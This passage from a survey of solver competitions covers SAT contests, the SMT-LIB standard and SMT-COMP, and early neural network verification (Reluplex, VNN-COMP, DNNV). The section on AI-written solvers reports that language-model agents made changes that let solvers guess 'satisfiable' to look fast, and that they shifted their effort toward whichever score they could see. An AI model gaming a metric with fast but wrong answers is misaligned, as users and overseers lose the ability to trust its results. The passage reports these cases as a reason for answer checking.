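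The contests and open code overlap as explanations, though, because later contest rules on open source gave every developer access to the previous winners. Early competitions did not require entrants to publish anything, and the source code of siege now seems to be lost. Limmat, which won in 2002, followed Chaff's ideas when Chaff's code was not available.

The contests' clearest contribution to the solvers themselves was probably to show developers which ideas were worth copying. Biere and colleagues report that many winners adopted SatELite after its success in 2005. Rsat, the 2007 winner, combined frequent restarts with phase saving, in which the solver remembers the last value of each variable and tries it first next time. This became standard in all solvers. Someone might have invented both techniques without a competition, but a public win on hundreds of instances gives other groups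 a good reason to spend time on them.

### What the organisers claim, and two objections

The organisers give the competitions a good deal of credit. Järvisalo and colleagues wrote in 2012 that these had "significantly contributed" to the fast progress of SAT solvers. *Overview and Analysis of the SAT Challenge 2012 Solver Competition* (Balint, Belov and colleagues, 2015) says yearly competitions spurred the advances of the previous 10 to 15 years. In a call for entries, SAT Competition wrote of keeping up the driving force behind better solvers, but also named new algorithms, better heuristics and refined implementation as reasons for their success.

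These judgements come from people who followed the field closely but also ran the contests. Biere and colleagues acknowledge the same conflict of interest for the museum, since all of them were participants or organisers. There is also no SAT community without competitions to compare against.

One objection is that developers tune their solvers to the competition's instances. They certainly test new techniques on past instances. The developers of the 2022 winner had access to the 2021 instances, and their solver unsurprisingly did better on these than the 2021 winner had. The organisers mainly guard against tuning by using new problems, which in recent years have made up at least 75 percent of the instances.

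Laurent Simon, one of the founders of the regular competitions, suspected that recent organisers select instances in a way that favours newer solvers, and that the apparent progress might disappear on the 2011 set. Biere and colleagues included that set and found the same progress. The 2022 winner also did far better on the 2002 instances than the solvers of that time, and they consider it unlikely that anyone tuned it on those instances.

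However, all six sets come from competitions, and the evidence from other uses is mixed. Biere and colleagues cite a study by Bruno Dutertre on formulas from SMT problems, in which solvers from 2019 beat MiniSat but finished in a different order than in the competition. The second-best SAT solver came seventh. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva compared MiniSat with the winners of 2016 to 2020 inside a program that calls the solver repeatedly to solve optimisation problems. They found no improvement over MiniSat except on two families of instances. In a more recent study, CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin at finding the variables that have the same value in every solution, a task that also calls the solver repeatedly. So solvers that do better in competitions often do better in other uses, but not always.

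The other objection is that contests reward small changes, because an entrant who modifies last year's winner has a much better chance than one who starts again with an untested idea. Many winners are indeed variants of an earlier winner. The reply is that the small changes accumulate, as the museum shows, and that larger jumps still happen every few years. The museum doesn't show which changes were useful, though. Biere and colleagues leave open whether modern solvers need all their techniques, and whether developers have dropped some old ones that would still help.

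### Solvers written by AI agents

Recently, AI systems have used the instances, the open code and the proof checkers to improve solvers with little human help. The first systems made limited changes. In *AutoSAT*, a language model rewrote some of a solver's heuristics (its rules for making choices during search). The resulting solver outperformed MiniSat on 12 of 19 datasets and Kissat on 4. *Automatically discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes a similar system, AutoModSAT, which adapts the heuristics to a given set of instances.

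SATLUTION, a system from NVIDIA, edits whole solvers that contain tens of thousands of lines of code. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave it five solvers from the 2024 competition and that year's 400 instances. In each cycle, one Claude model planned a change and another wrote the code. If the new version passed the correctness tests, 800 processor nodes ran it on all the instances in about an hour, and the models used the results to plan the next change.

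After 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues tested the evolved solvers on the 2025 competition instances, which the agents had never seen. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344. On the same computers, the competition's winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331, slightly more than in the official results because the hardware was different. SATLUTION's code is not public, so other developers cannot build on these solvers as they did on MiniSat.

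The correctness tests were essential because some of the agents' changes made a solver stop early and guess that the formula was satisfiable, which can look extremely fast if nobody checks the answers. Each version first had to compile and solve 115 easy formulas. On a larger set, a program then checked every satisfying assignment, and a DRAT checker verified every proof of unsatisfiability. In an early trial of 20 cycles without fixed rules for the agents, seven cycles failed and eight produced much slower solvers. In the main run, the tests rejected four versions for wrong answers or invalid proofs, and no version that passed them answered wrongly on the competition instances.

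The agents also responded to how they were scored. While the main measure was the number of instances solved, they mostly improved the solvers on unsatisfiable formulas. Yu and colleagues withheld the PAR-2 score until after cycle 33 to keep the agents from simply optimising for it. Once the agents could see it, they shifted their effort to satisfiable formulas, where faster solutions reduce the score more.

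The official 2025 results show a similar pattern. According to Codel and colleagues, the winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 173 satisfiable and 154 unsatisfiable instances, while the runner-up solved 163 and 158. The winner's developers had used a language model to optimise their solver. For 2026, the SAT Competition created separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which cannot win the regular prizes.

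In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had an agent write solvers from scratch, each for one kind of formula. They used the Global Benchmark Database, which contains 31,809 formulas from more than 20 years of competitions, sorted into 189 families by origin. They let the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, study 80 percent of a family's formulas and tested its solver on the other 20 percent. A solver took an hour and a half to produce and cost $37 on average.

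For each family, Green and colleagues compared the best specialist with whichever of the last four competition winners had done best on the training instances. The specialists had the better PAR-2 score in 121 of the 189 families. Across all families, they improved the score by a geometric mean factor of 12, or 5 including the time to check the answers. One specialist recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves that there are more rooks than rows. A general-purpose solver has to search through clauses in which the chessboard is no longer explicit.

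Proof checking sometimes cancels the gain. In one family, the specialist's score was 917 times better before checking but more than three times worse afterwards, because it quickly wrote proofs that take very long to check.

Green and colleagues also combined more than a hundred prototype specialists into a general-purpose solver, which won what they call the SAT track of the 2026 competition. They list satsuma-iter+kissat as the overall winner.

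They argue that nobody needs to trust such a solver, since a small verified program can check each answer. When they ran the specialized solvers on other families, the checkers rejected answers in seven combinations of solver and family. A bug in one of the checking tools caused six of the seven. In the other, the solver lost minus signs when a very long line crossed the end of its read buffer, so it solved a different formula.

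These experiments come closer to testing the causes of progress than the historical studies do. The agents had no contest to win while they worked, but a large set of instances, a score and a reliable way to reject wrong answers were enough for substantial improvement. They also relied on earlier human work. SATLUTION began with five strong solvers, and the specialists mostly used algorithms from the literature.

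### Conditions to look for in other fields

The history of SAT does not reveal how much each cause contributed, because they were all at work together. It does suggest four conditions that helped, and one can check whether another field, such as neural network verification, meets them:

- The file format has a fixed meaning, so if two solvers disagree about a file, at least one of them has a bug.
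- Answers are cheap enough to check that the organisers can check all of them, including the unsat ones. Otherwise a contest may reward programs for being fast and wrong.
- Many people outside the field use the programs. In SAT, they work on problems such as circuit design, software verification and the installation of software packages. They supply realistic instances, and they have a reason to want faster solvers even if there is no contest.
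- Developers can reuse each other's code. A newcomer can then take last year's winner, change one part and find out whether it helps.

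## SMT-LIB and SMT-COMP, from 2003

A simple file format was enough for SAT, but SMT solvers in the early 2000s supported different theories (such as arithmetic, arrays and functions), often in their own input languages. Barrett, Deters and colleagues (2013) recall in *6 Years of SMT-COMP* that it was unclear how the solvers compared in speed or in what their languages could express.

The same symbol could also mean different things in different solvers. Take two 8-bit numbers a and b, with the constraints b = 0 and a / b = 5. These have a solution if division by zero may return any value, but not if it always returns 255. Both conventions are reasonable, so two solvers without bugs could give opposite answers. *The SMT Competition 2015–2018* (Weber, Conchon and colleagues, 2019) reports that SMT-COMP, the yearly contest for SMT solvers, left out 11,966 instances in 2015 and 2016 because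 people were still debating what operations like bit-vector division meant.

Silvio Ranise and Cesare Tinelli founded the SMT-LIB initiative in 2002, after a proposal by Alessandro Armando (SMT-LIB's *Credits*), and published a first draft of the format in 2003. Version 1.0, released in July 2004, contained a language for defining theories, such as the theory of arrays, and an input language for solvers. At that point no solver could read the format, and the library of test problems was empty.

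Version 2.0, by Clark Barrett, Aaron Stump and Tinelli, appeared in March 2010. It simplified the syntax and turned each file into a script of commands, which another program can also send to a solver one at a time. Versions 2.5 and 2.6 were largely compatible with it, so older solvers could still compete with few changes. The current version, 2.7, adds functions that work for many types and functions that take other functions as arguments (Tinelli, *Announcing Version 2.7 of SMT-LIB*, 2025). The latest release of *The SMT-LIB Standard* dates from 27 March 2026. Version 3 has been in preparation since at least 2021.

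### A script, line by line

Here is a small problem in linear arithmetic:

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-fun x () Real)
(declare-fun y () Real)
(assert (<= (+ x (* 3.0 y)) 10.0))
(assert (>= x 4.0))
(assert (> y 2.0))
(check-sat)
(exit)
```

The first line names the logic, which is linear arithmetic over the real numbers. The next two lines declare the unknowns x and y. SMT-LIB treats an unknown number as a function without arguments, which is why the brackets are empty. Each "assert" adds a constraint. Operators come before their arguments, so the first constraint is x + 3y ≤ 10, and the other two are x ≥ 4 and y > 2. The command "check-sat" tells the solver to check whether all the constraints can be true at the same time, and "exit" ends the session.

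The answer is unsat, because x + 3y must be greater than 4 + 6 = 10. If the last constraint were y ≥ 2, the answer would be sat, with x = 4 and y = 2 as the only solution. The command "get-model" would then print these values.

### The example network as a script

The same language can describe a neural network. This script contains the example network f(x0, x1) = ReLU(x0 − x1) and the query whether its output can reach 0.4:

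```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-fun x0 () Real)
(declare-fun x1 () Real)
(declare-fun s () Real)
(declare-fun y0 () Real)
(assert (and (>= x0 0.0) (<= x0 0.5)))
(assert (and (>= x1 0.0) (<= x1 1.0)))
(assert (= s (- x0 x1)))
(assert (or (and (> s 0.0) (= y0 s))
            (and (<= s 0.0) (= y0 0.0))))
(assert (>= y0 0.4))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The first two assertions limit the inputs. The third defines s as the weighted sum inside the node, and the fourth joins the active and inactive cases of the ReLU with an "or". The last assertion describes the violation.

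The answer is sat, as before, and changing 0.4 to 0.8 makes it unsat. So an SMT solver can verify a neural network without any built-in support for neural networks. The drawback is the size of the file. Each ReLU node needs two declarations and two assertions, one for its sum and one for its two cases, and the sum has one product for each input. A layer of 1,000 nodes that each take 1,000 inputs therefore adds 2,000 declarations, 2,000 assertions and a million products. At about 20 characters per product, a network with 100 million weights would take about two gigabytes of text. The largest instance in the 2018 SMT-LIB library was about one gigabyte.

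The script also flattens the network into a list of constraints, so a program that computes bounds layer by layer would first have to identify the layers. VNN-LIB later adopted SMT-LIB's notation for assertions but kept the network in a separate file.

### Logics

A logic is a declared fragment of the full SMT-LIB language, and its name abbreviates its features. In QF_LRA, "QF" means quantifier-free (no "for all" or "there exists"), "L" means linear and "RA" means real arithmetic. QF_NRA also allows products of variables, and QF_LIA uses integers instead of reals. Choosing reals or integers can change the answer. For example, 0 < x < 1 is sat over the reals but unsat over the integers.

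The letters "UF" stand for uninterpreted functions, about which a solver knows only that equal arguments give equal results. Weber and colleagues use this example from QF_UFLIA:

x ≤ y, y ≤ x, P(f(x) − f(y)), not P(0)

The first two constraints make x and y equal. Then f(x) and f(y) are equal too, whatever f is, and their difference is 0. So P(0) would have to be both true and false, and the answer is unsat.

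The fragments are mostly defined around the algorithms that exist for them. In difference logic, for example, every arithmetic constraint limits the difference of two variables, as in a − b ≤ −1. If a script also contains b − c ≤ −1 and c − a ≤ 1, adding all three gives 0 ≤ −1, a contradiction. A solver can find such contradictions by treating each constraint as an arrow between two variables, labeled with its bound, and looking for a loop whose labels add up to less than zero. This is much simpler than the methods for general linear arithmetic.

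Logics also let developers state exactly what their solver supports. A solver for difference logic can be useful and compete without handling arrays or strings. By 2018 the library had 51 logics for ordinary problems.

This matters most to people whose tools generate scripts for them. A software verification tool might translate a program and a possible error into a query, and report that the error cannot occur if the answer is unsat. The tool's developers need to know that the solver's "/" is the operation they meant. A shared standard lets them run the same query on two solvers and compare the answers. Because the script contains the whole problem, it means the same thing years later on another machine. Roy and colleagues say that a formal semantics is needed to prove that a tool generates correct queries, or that a solver may simplify them in a certain way.

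### The competition

The organisers started SMT-COMP in 2005 mainly to get people to adopt the SMT-LIB format. Within a year of Version 1.0, 12 solvers could read SMT-LIB files and the library contained 1,360 instances. Barrett and colleagues doubt that adoption would have been as fast without the contest. They helped run both projects, but the timing supports their view, and entrants had to write a parser for the format to compete.

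The contest has a division for each logic or, more recently, for each group of related logics, and developers choose which to enter. This leaves some divisions with few entrants. In 2010 there were 19 divisions and only 10 solvers. CVC3 won eight divisions and was the only entrant in each. Under the current rules, a division needs solvers from at least two teams.

Unlike the SAT competition, SMT-COMP takes its instances from the public SMT-LIB library. The organisers rename variables and reorder formulas so that a solver cannot simply look up the answer. In 2026 they set the random seed by adding numbers from the entrants to a New York Stock Exchange figure that nobody could know in advance.

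The library contains some very large families of similar instances, so a plain count of solved instances would favour solvers that do well on those families. From 2016 the organisers therefore gave each instance in a family of size F the weight (1 + ln F) / F. A family of 100 counts about 5.6 times as much as a family of one, not 100 times. Weber and colleagues later discovered that the scoring scripts had identified families incorrectly for three years. Correcting this would have changed only five division winners, so the weights may not matter much.

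From 2015 to 2018, the solvers ran on every eligible instance, which meant 333,241 instances in the 2018 Main Track. The organisers have since returned to sampling. The 2025 edition still took almost ten years of processor time, so Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, reduced the selection again. They take 500 + (n − 1,000)/10 instances from a logic with n > 1,000 instances, for example 1,500 out of 11,000.

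### Incremental solving, cores and models

Users often want more from a solver than one answer, and SMT-COMP has added tracks for this. The 2026 edition had five.

The Single Query Track is the original contest, with one "check-sat" per script and a 20-minute limit. The experimental Parallel Track uses the same kind of problem on a machine with 128 processors.

In the Incremental Track, which dates from 2011, a script contains many "check-sat" commands and adds and withdraws constraints between them. A model checker might use a solver this way while it explores longer and longer runs of a program. A separate program sends each command only after the solver has responded to the previous one, so the solver cannot look ahead.

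In the Unsat-Core Track, a solver explains an unsat answer by returning an unsat core, a subset of the assertions that is already contradictory. If the first script above also contained x ≥ 0, a core could leave it out. A solver's score is the number of assertions it removes, so a core of 7 assertions out of 100 earns 93 points. Other solvers then check the core, and it counts as valid if more of them answer unsat than sat.

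In the Model-Validation Track, introduced in 2019, solvers must supply a solution, called a model, for each satisfiable instance, and the program Dolmen checks it. In the 2025 results for QF_LIA (SMT-COMP, 2025), OpenSMT produced 3,975 correct models for 4,158 instances and Yices2 produced 3,870, but Yices2 won under a time limit of 24 seconds.

The 24-second ranking exists because a verification tool may send a solver thousands of easy queries, and a delay of a second on each can matter more than one very hard query. Long time limits can also hide differences between solvers. In the 2025 division for equality, Yices2 solved all 3,821 instances and OpenSMT all but one, though OpenSMT needed more than four times as much processor time (SMT-COMP, *QF_Equality (Single Query Track)*, 2025). *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) reports a similar effect for primo, a QF_LRA solver written with AI. On the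 519 QF_LRA instances selected for the 2026 competition, four configurations of primo and OpenSMT came within five instances of each other at 1,200 seconds. In an earlier comparison with a 30-second limit, the gap was 63 instances.

### Wrong answers

In 2009 Robert Brummayer and Armin Biere presented a fuzzer, a program that generates random SMT formulas. With it they got wrong answers from six well-known bit-vector solvers and crashed others. Because the semantics is fixed, a disagreement between two solvers is enough to reveal a bug, even if nobody knows the right answer.

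The organisers responded in 2010 by including some of the fuzzer's formulas in every division. These were the only instances from outside the public library, so developers had a good reason to run the fuzzer on their solvers before the competition.

SMT-COMP was more lenient about wrong answers than the SAT competition. In 2005 a correct answer earned one point, a false "unsat" lost eight and a false "sat" lost four. From 2006 both errors lost eight points, and a solver with more than three in one division was disqualified from the whole contest. The organisers dropped disqualification in 2009 after it affected Alt-Ergo, a new entrant whose developers had assumed that "sat" would count as "unknown" for formulas with quantifiers. The developers quickly fixed the misunderstanding, but the website still listed their solver as disqualified.

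Barrett and colleagues defend this tolerance by pointing to the size of SMT solvers, typically 40,000 to 60,000 lines of code, and to complaints that the contest was already too hard to enter. By 2015 the rules within each division were stricter again, and any solver with a wrong answer ranked below all solvers without one. The overall ranking remains more lenient. In 2026 a solver that solves everything in a division gets 1 point, before an adjustment for the division's size, and one that makes any error gets −2. If a solver makes an error with probability p and otherwise solves everything, its expected score is (1 − p) − 2p, so entering the division raises its overall score on average when p is below one third. The organisers chose the penalty with this calculation in mind, to avoid discouraging new solvers.

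The organisers can penalise a wrong answer only if they can detect it. Until 2015 the contest used only instances whose answer was known. Critics said this rewarded imitating existing solvers. Since 2017 the main track has also included instances whose answer is unknown. The organisers accept any answer to these unless two solvers with no other known errors disagree, in which case they remove the instance. There were 79 disagreements in 2016, one in 2017 and none in 2018, and each involved a bug in a solver.

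The decline is encouraging, but the method cannot detect an error that all solvers share, or any error when there is neither a known answer nor a second solver to compare with. In 2018, for example, all 72,705 instances in the new division for strings had unknown answers, and CVC4 was the only solver that supported it. Newer theories also seem more error-prone. In 2017, every solver in the floating-point division except Z3 gave at least one wrong answer.

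Proofs would solve the problem, as they did for SAT, but an SMT proof needs rules for every theory involved. Barrett and colleagues described a common proof format as an open research problem. Weber and colleagues mentioned a possible track for proofs in 2019, though they worried about the work it would take. The 2022 edition had an experimental track in which developers could exhibit proofs, but the 2026 edition had none. Some solvers check their own answers. The 2026 competition version of SMTInterpol, for example, checks its proofs and models before reporting a result, except for sat answers to formulas with quantifiers. Random testing also continues. Dominik Winterer, who chaired the 2026 contest, has run large campaigns to find wrong answers in SMT solvers.

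### Progress and shared ideas

Barrett and colleagues ran the QF_LRA winners of 2005 to 2010 on the same 202 instances. The 2005 winner, Simplics, solved 166 and gave two wrong answers. The 2006 winner, Yices 1.0, solved 183, thanks to a new version of the simplex algorithm for linear arithmetic. Results changed little after that, and the best later winner solved 186.

They say other divisions usually followed the same pattern. Someone has a good idea for one theory, most other solvers adopt it, and progress in that division then slows while another improves. Quantifiers improved in 2007, bit-vectors in 2008 and integer arithmetic in 2010. In SAT, by contrast, one improvement helps on almost all problems.

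Later figures are harder to interpret. Weber and colleagues counted how many instances at least one solver could solve, using only instances shared by two consecutive contests. The number fell by 3.5 percent from 2015 to 2016, then rose by 3.9 percent from 2016 to 2017. It fell because Z3 skipped the floating-point division in 2016, not because solvers had got worse. More than 5,600 instances in that division had been solved only by Z3.

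SMT developers made this progress with less open code than SAT developers had. Of the 35 solvers that entered by 2010, 15 were closed source, including Yices, Z3, MathSAT and Barcelogic, which were among the strongest. The organisers feared that commercial developers would stay away if they had to publish their code. Ideas still spread through papers, and the simplex algorithm from Yices became the most common one for linear arithmetic. So a field can progress with less open code if developers describe their methods well enough for others to rebuild them.

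Building directly on another team's solver is now more common, and the 2026 rules are meant to ensure the right people get credit. Anyone who enters an extended version of another team's solver must publish the source code, and can win a division only if the new version improves the original's PAR-2 score by at least 10 percent.

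## Neural network verification without a common format, 2017 to 2020

By 2017, anyone with a DIMACS or SMT-LIB file could run dozens of solvers on it. But most tools for verifying neural networks read only their own input format. One of these was Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues presented that year.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues took their test networks from ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that fit into less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. Its five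 outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

Earlier verifiers could handle only 10 to 20 hidden nodes, and each of these networks has 300. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm to repair violated ReLUs as well. For example, given the network f(x0, x1) = ReLU(x0 − x1), the query y0 ≥ 0.4, and a variable s for x0 − x1, Reluplex starts with every variable at 0. This violates y0 ≥ 0.4, so it raises y0 to 0.4. Now y0 differs from ReLU(s), so it raises s to 0.4. Then s differs from x0 − x1, so it raises x0 to 0.4. All constraints now hold, and the answer is sat with the input (0.4, 0).

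Reluplex did not always have to split the problem into an active and an inactive case for a ReLU. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues let it split on a ReLU only after it had repaired that ReLU five times. Once it had split on about 10 percent of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

They tested ten properties. The table shows six of them, with the total running time over all the networks in each row.

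| Desired property | Networks | Answer | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 | unsat | 110 |
| The same | 4 | none (time-out) | – |
| Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" (first version) | 42 | unsat | 7.8 |
| Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" (second version) | 42 | unsat | 3.5 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | unsat | 5.4 |
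| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | none (time-out) | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | sat | 11.1 |

The counterexample in the last row confirmed a discrepancy between network and table that had already shown up in simulations.

Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, on eight simple queries with a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. Gurobi solved three, Yices and MathSAT two each, and CVC4 and Z3 none. The SMT solvers had no built-in support for ReLU and used exact arithmetic, which is slower than the floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex but avoids rounding errors. The eight queries came from two networks and were all satisfiable, so the comparison does not show how the tools differ at proving that a property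 holds.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

The NP-completeness proof in the same paper connects neural networks to SAT. The problem is in NP because a counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it. To show that the problem is also NP-hard, Katz and colleagues turn any SAT formula into a network and a query, so a fast method for all network queries would also solve SAT fast.

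Take the formula (p or r) and (not p or q) and (not q or not r) again. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not p" becomes 1 − p. For each clause, the network adds up the entries and computes 1 − ReLU(1 − sum). This is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 otherwise. The output is the total over the three clauses:

y = [1 − ReLU(1 − p − r)] + [1 − ReLU(p − q)] + [1 − ReLU(q + r − 1)]

The query is whether y can be 3. The satisfying assignment from before, p = q = 1 and r = 0, gives y = 3. Setting all three variables to 0 gives y = 2, because the first clause contributes nothing.

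However, a network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. For example, the formula with all four possible clauses over two variables is unsatisfiable. But if both variables are 0.5, the values of the literals in each clause add up to 1, so the output reaches 4 and the query is sat. The construction therefore needs an extra part that forces each input close to 0 or 1.

Katz and colleagues use ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this rules out nothing. Even x = 0.5 is allowed, because it gives 0. The theorem still holds. One easy fix is to require x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) to be 0, since this expression is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive everywhere in between.

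### Running someone else's verifier

The ACAS Xu networks came as .nnet files. This plain-text format lists the layer sizes, values for scaling the inputs and outputs, and then the weights. It suits fully connected ReLU networks and little else. The properties were part of Reluplex's program code rather than stored in a file.

Other groups made their own choices. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *DNNV* (2021), listed the formats of 13 verifiers:

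| Verifier | Network | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | .nnet | program code |
| Neurify | its own variant of .nnet | program code |
| Planet, BaB, BaBSB | RLV, a format for both | RLV |
| MIPVerify | Julia code | Julia code |
| DeepZono, DeepPoly, RefineZono, RefinePoly | ONNX or two formats of their own | Python code for these four |
| Marabou | .nnet or ONNX | Python code for Marabou |
| nnenum | ONNX | Python code for nnenum |
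| VeriNet | ONNX or Neurify's format | Python code for VeriNet |

Several tools in the table read ONNX, but each supported only some of its operations. ERAN, which includes the four tools in the DeepPoly row, supported 22, nnenum 15, and Marabou and VeriNet 12 each. An ONNX network that one tool accepted could therefore fail in another.

In 2019, anyone who wanted to try Neurify on their own image classifier first had to write the network in Neurify's format, which was possible only if the network consisted of convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, with ReLU throughout. (A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image.) To check a new kind of property, they had to add the constraints to Neurify's source code and recompile it. To compare the result with MIPVerify, they had to repeat the work in Julia.

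Mistakes in this work could easily go unnoticed. Many networks expect scaled inputs. In an example from Shriver and colleagues that uses pictures of clothing, one subtracts 0.2860 from each pixel value and divides by 0.3530, so a change of 0.1 in a pixel becomes a change of about 0.28 in the network's input. Someone who forgets the scaling and enters 0.1 checks a range only about a third as wide as intended, and may get unsat for a network that isn't robust. Botoeva (2020), in *2020 Benchmark Proposal*, offered aircraft networks to ARCH-COMP, a related contest for control systems. Another participant asked whether they were available in ONNX and whether there was any scaling.

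As a result, most test problems were used only by the tool that introduced them. ACAS Xu was an exception because several groups made the effort to convert it. Neurify's networks for steering a car could also have served as a benchmark, but according to Shriver and colleagues, their format had kept any other verifier from using them.

### The proposal to copy SMT-LIB

In March 2019, researchers from formal verification, security and machine learning met at Stanford for an AAAI symposium on verifying neural networks. Clark Barrett, one of the leaders of SMT-LIB, chaired it with Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London. The last hour of the programme was scheduled for a discussion of benchmark formats (AAAI, 2019). Baldini, Barrett and colleagues (2019) write in *Reports of the AAAI 2019 Spring Symposium Series* that the participants wanted to collect benchmarks in a standard format, as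 SMT-LIB had done. Barrett and Armando Tacchella of the University of Genoa agreed to lead the effort, and Barrett opened a mailing list for the field in April.

The project became VNN-LIB. Years before Reluplex, Tacchella and Luca Pulina had used SMT solvers to verify networks of up to 20 hidden nodes. Both later co-wrote *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023), which explains the reasoning and names four models: TPTP for theorem provers, SATLIB for SAT, QBFLIB for Boolean formulas with quantifiers, and SMT-LIB. Demarchi and colleagues write that these libraries and their competitions contributed substantially to progress in each field, and they expect the same for neural networks. They offer no measurements, and in SAT the shared library was only one of several possible causes of progress.

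They also warned that networks are less standardised than formulas in DIMACS CNF and harder to describe, partly because machine learning researchers keep inventing new kinds of layers. Their solution was to write properties in SMT-LIB's notation and networks in ONNX, but to allow at first only 21 ONNX operators whose meaning they considered well understood. They left residual networks (in which some connections skip layers) and recurrent networks for later. In 2026 Roy and colleagues still described ONNX's semantics as informal and constantly evolving.

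### The first VNN-COMP, 2020

Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University and Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University organised the first competition. In February, Johnson (2020) sent the mailing list the *VNN-COMP 2020 Call for Participation*, which gave SMT-LIB as an example of standardisation that had helped a field advance. The organisers wanted to share benchmarks, encourage the use of ONNX, make progress on VNN-LIB and find out which methods worked for which problems. Because the field was young, they planned a "friendly" contest without rankings. Participants would run their tools beforehand and discuss the results at a workshop, which took place online in July.

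Eight tools took part: ERAN, MIPVerify, nnenum, NNV, Oval, PeregriNN, Venus and VeriNet. There were five benchmarks in three categories, according to Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*:

- fully connected ReLU networks, with one benchmark from ACAS Xu and one from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits;
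- fully connected networks with sigmoid or tanh, two smooth activation functions, with one MNIST benchmark;
- convolutional networks, with one benchmark from MNIST and one from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

Only one team entered all three categories, and the average tool ran on three of the five benchmarks. The largest network had 855,600 parameters. Participants supplied some of the material, including three MNIST networks from SAIL (2020), the Imperial College group that entered Venus and VeriNet.

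Each team ran its own tool on its own hardware and reported the times. The machines had between 4 and 40 processors and between 16 and 756 gigabytes of memory, so Brix and colleagues call the results incomparable. Suppose one tool needs 100 seconds with 40 processors and another needs 300 seconds with 4. On the smaller machine, the first tool would take 1,000 seconds if its work divides perfectly among processors, but still 100 seconds if it uses only one, so the reported times aren't enough to tell which tool is faster. The same uncertainty applies to SAIL's announcement that both its tools were among the top performers on several benchmarks.

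The contest would not have been fully fair even on identical machines, because there was no common file for the properties. Each team had to express every property in its own tool's terms, and a mistake in doing so could change the problem. SAT researchers had avoided both difficulties by 2002, when the organisers ran every solver themselves on the same DIMACS files. The 2020 contest achieved its more modest aim of giving the groups a shared set of problems.

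### DNNV, a translator for 13 verifiers

Shriver and colleagues at the University of Virginia wrote DNNV, a translator that works with existing verifiers as they are, because a common format helps only if developers adapt their tools to it. The user supplies an ONNX network, a property and the name of one of the 13 verifiers listed above. There was no standard language for properties, so they added DNNP to the existing ones. DNNP builds on Python, so a user can load and scale images with the same code that prepared them for training.

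DNNV first simplifies the network, replacing operations that many verifiers lack with more common ones that compute the same function. One such operation is batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored mean from a value, divides by a stored standard deviation, multiplies by one constant and adds another. Suppose a layer computes 2x + 1, and the normalisation after it has mean 3, standard deviation 2 and constants 6 and 5. Together they compute

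6 · (2x + 1 − 3) / 2 + 5 = 6x − 1

DNNV therefore replaces both with a single layer that has weight 6 and constant −1. A verifier that does not support batch normalisation can then process the network.

DNNV then reduces the property to a form the verifier accepts. MIPVerify, for example, can check only robustness. Suppose the example network should satisfy y0 < 0.4. DNNV negates this to get the violation, y0 ≥ 0.4, and adds layers to the network that produce two new outputs, ReLU(0.4 − y0) and 0. The first is larger than the second exactly when the property holds, so DNNV has turned the property into a robustness property, which requires the first output to always be larger. At the input (0.5, 0), y0 is 0.5 and both new outputs are 0, so the property is violated.

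If a violation requires several conditions at once, DNNV adds up one such ReLU term for each, and the sum is 0 only if every condition is met. If a property can be violated in several ways, DNNV creates a separate problem for each. Checking robustness with ten classes takes nine problems, one for every wrong class, and the property holds only if all nine are unsat.

DNNV then writes the network and the property in the verifier's format, runs the verifier, and converts the answer to sat, unsat or unknown. If the answer is sat, DNNV runs the network on the counterexample to confirm the violation. This check detects a false sat, whether the verifier or the translation caused it, but not a false unsat.

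To measure the benefit, Shriver and colleagues collected 19 benchmarks from papers on the 13 verifiers. Of the 247 verifier-benchmark pairs, they excluded 24 in which the verifier could not handle the benchmark's activation functions. In the remaining 223, the verifier could run on the benchmark in 68 (30 percent) without DNNV and 166 (74 percent) with it. With DNNV, Planet could run on 16 benchmarks instead of 5, and nnenum on 13 instead of 1. These figures do not show how often a verifier finishes or whether the added layers slow it down.

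The translator also needs upkeep. About 2,000 of DNNV's 8,400 lines of code connect it to the 13 verifiers. Planet took 437 lines, while BaB and BaBSB needed only 89 because they reuse Planet's translation. When a verifier's input format changes, someone has to update this code, usually not the verifier's developer.

A translator was still useful alongside a standard format. VNN-COMP adopted ONNX and the first version of VNN-LIB in 2021, but verifiers still differed in the operations they supported. Brix and colleagues therefore advised new entrants to use the translator DNNV for operations such as max-pooling, which returns the largest of several values. DNNV can convert max-pooling into ReLU layers, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

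## VNN-LIB 1.0, ONNX and the competition rules, from 2021

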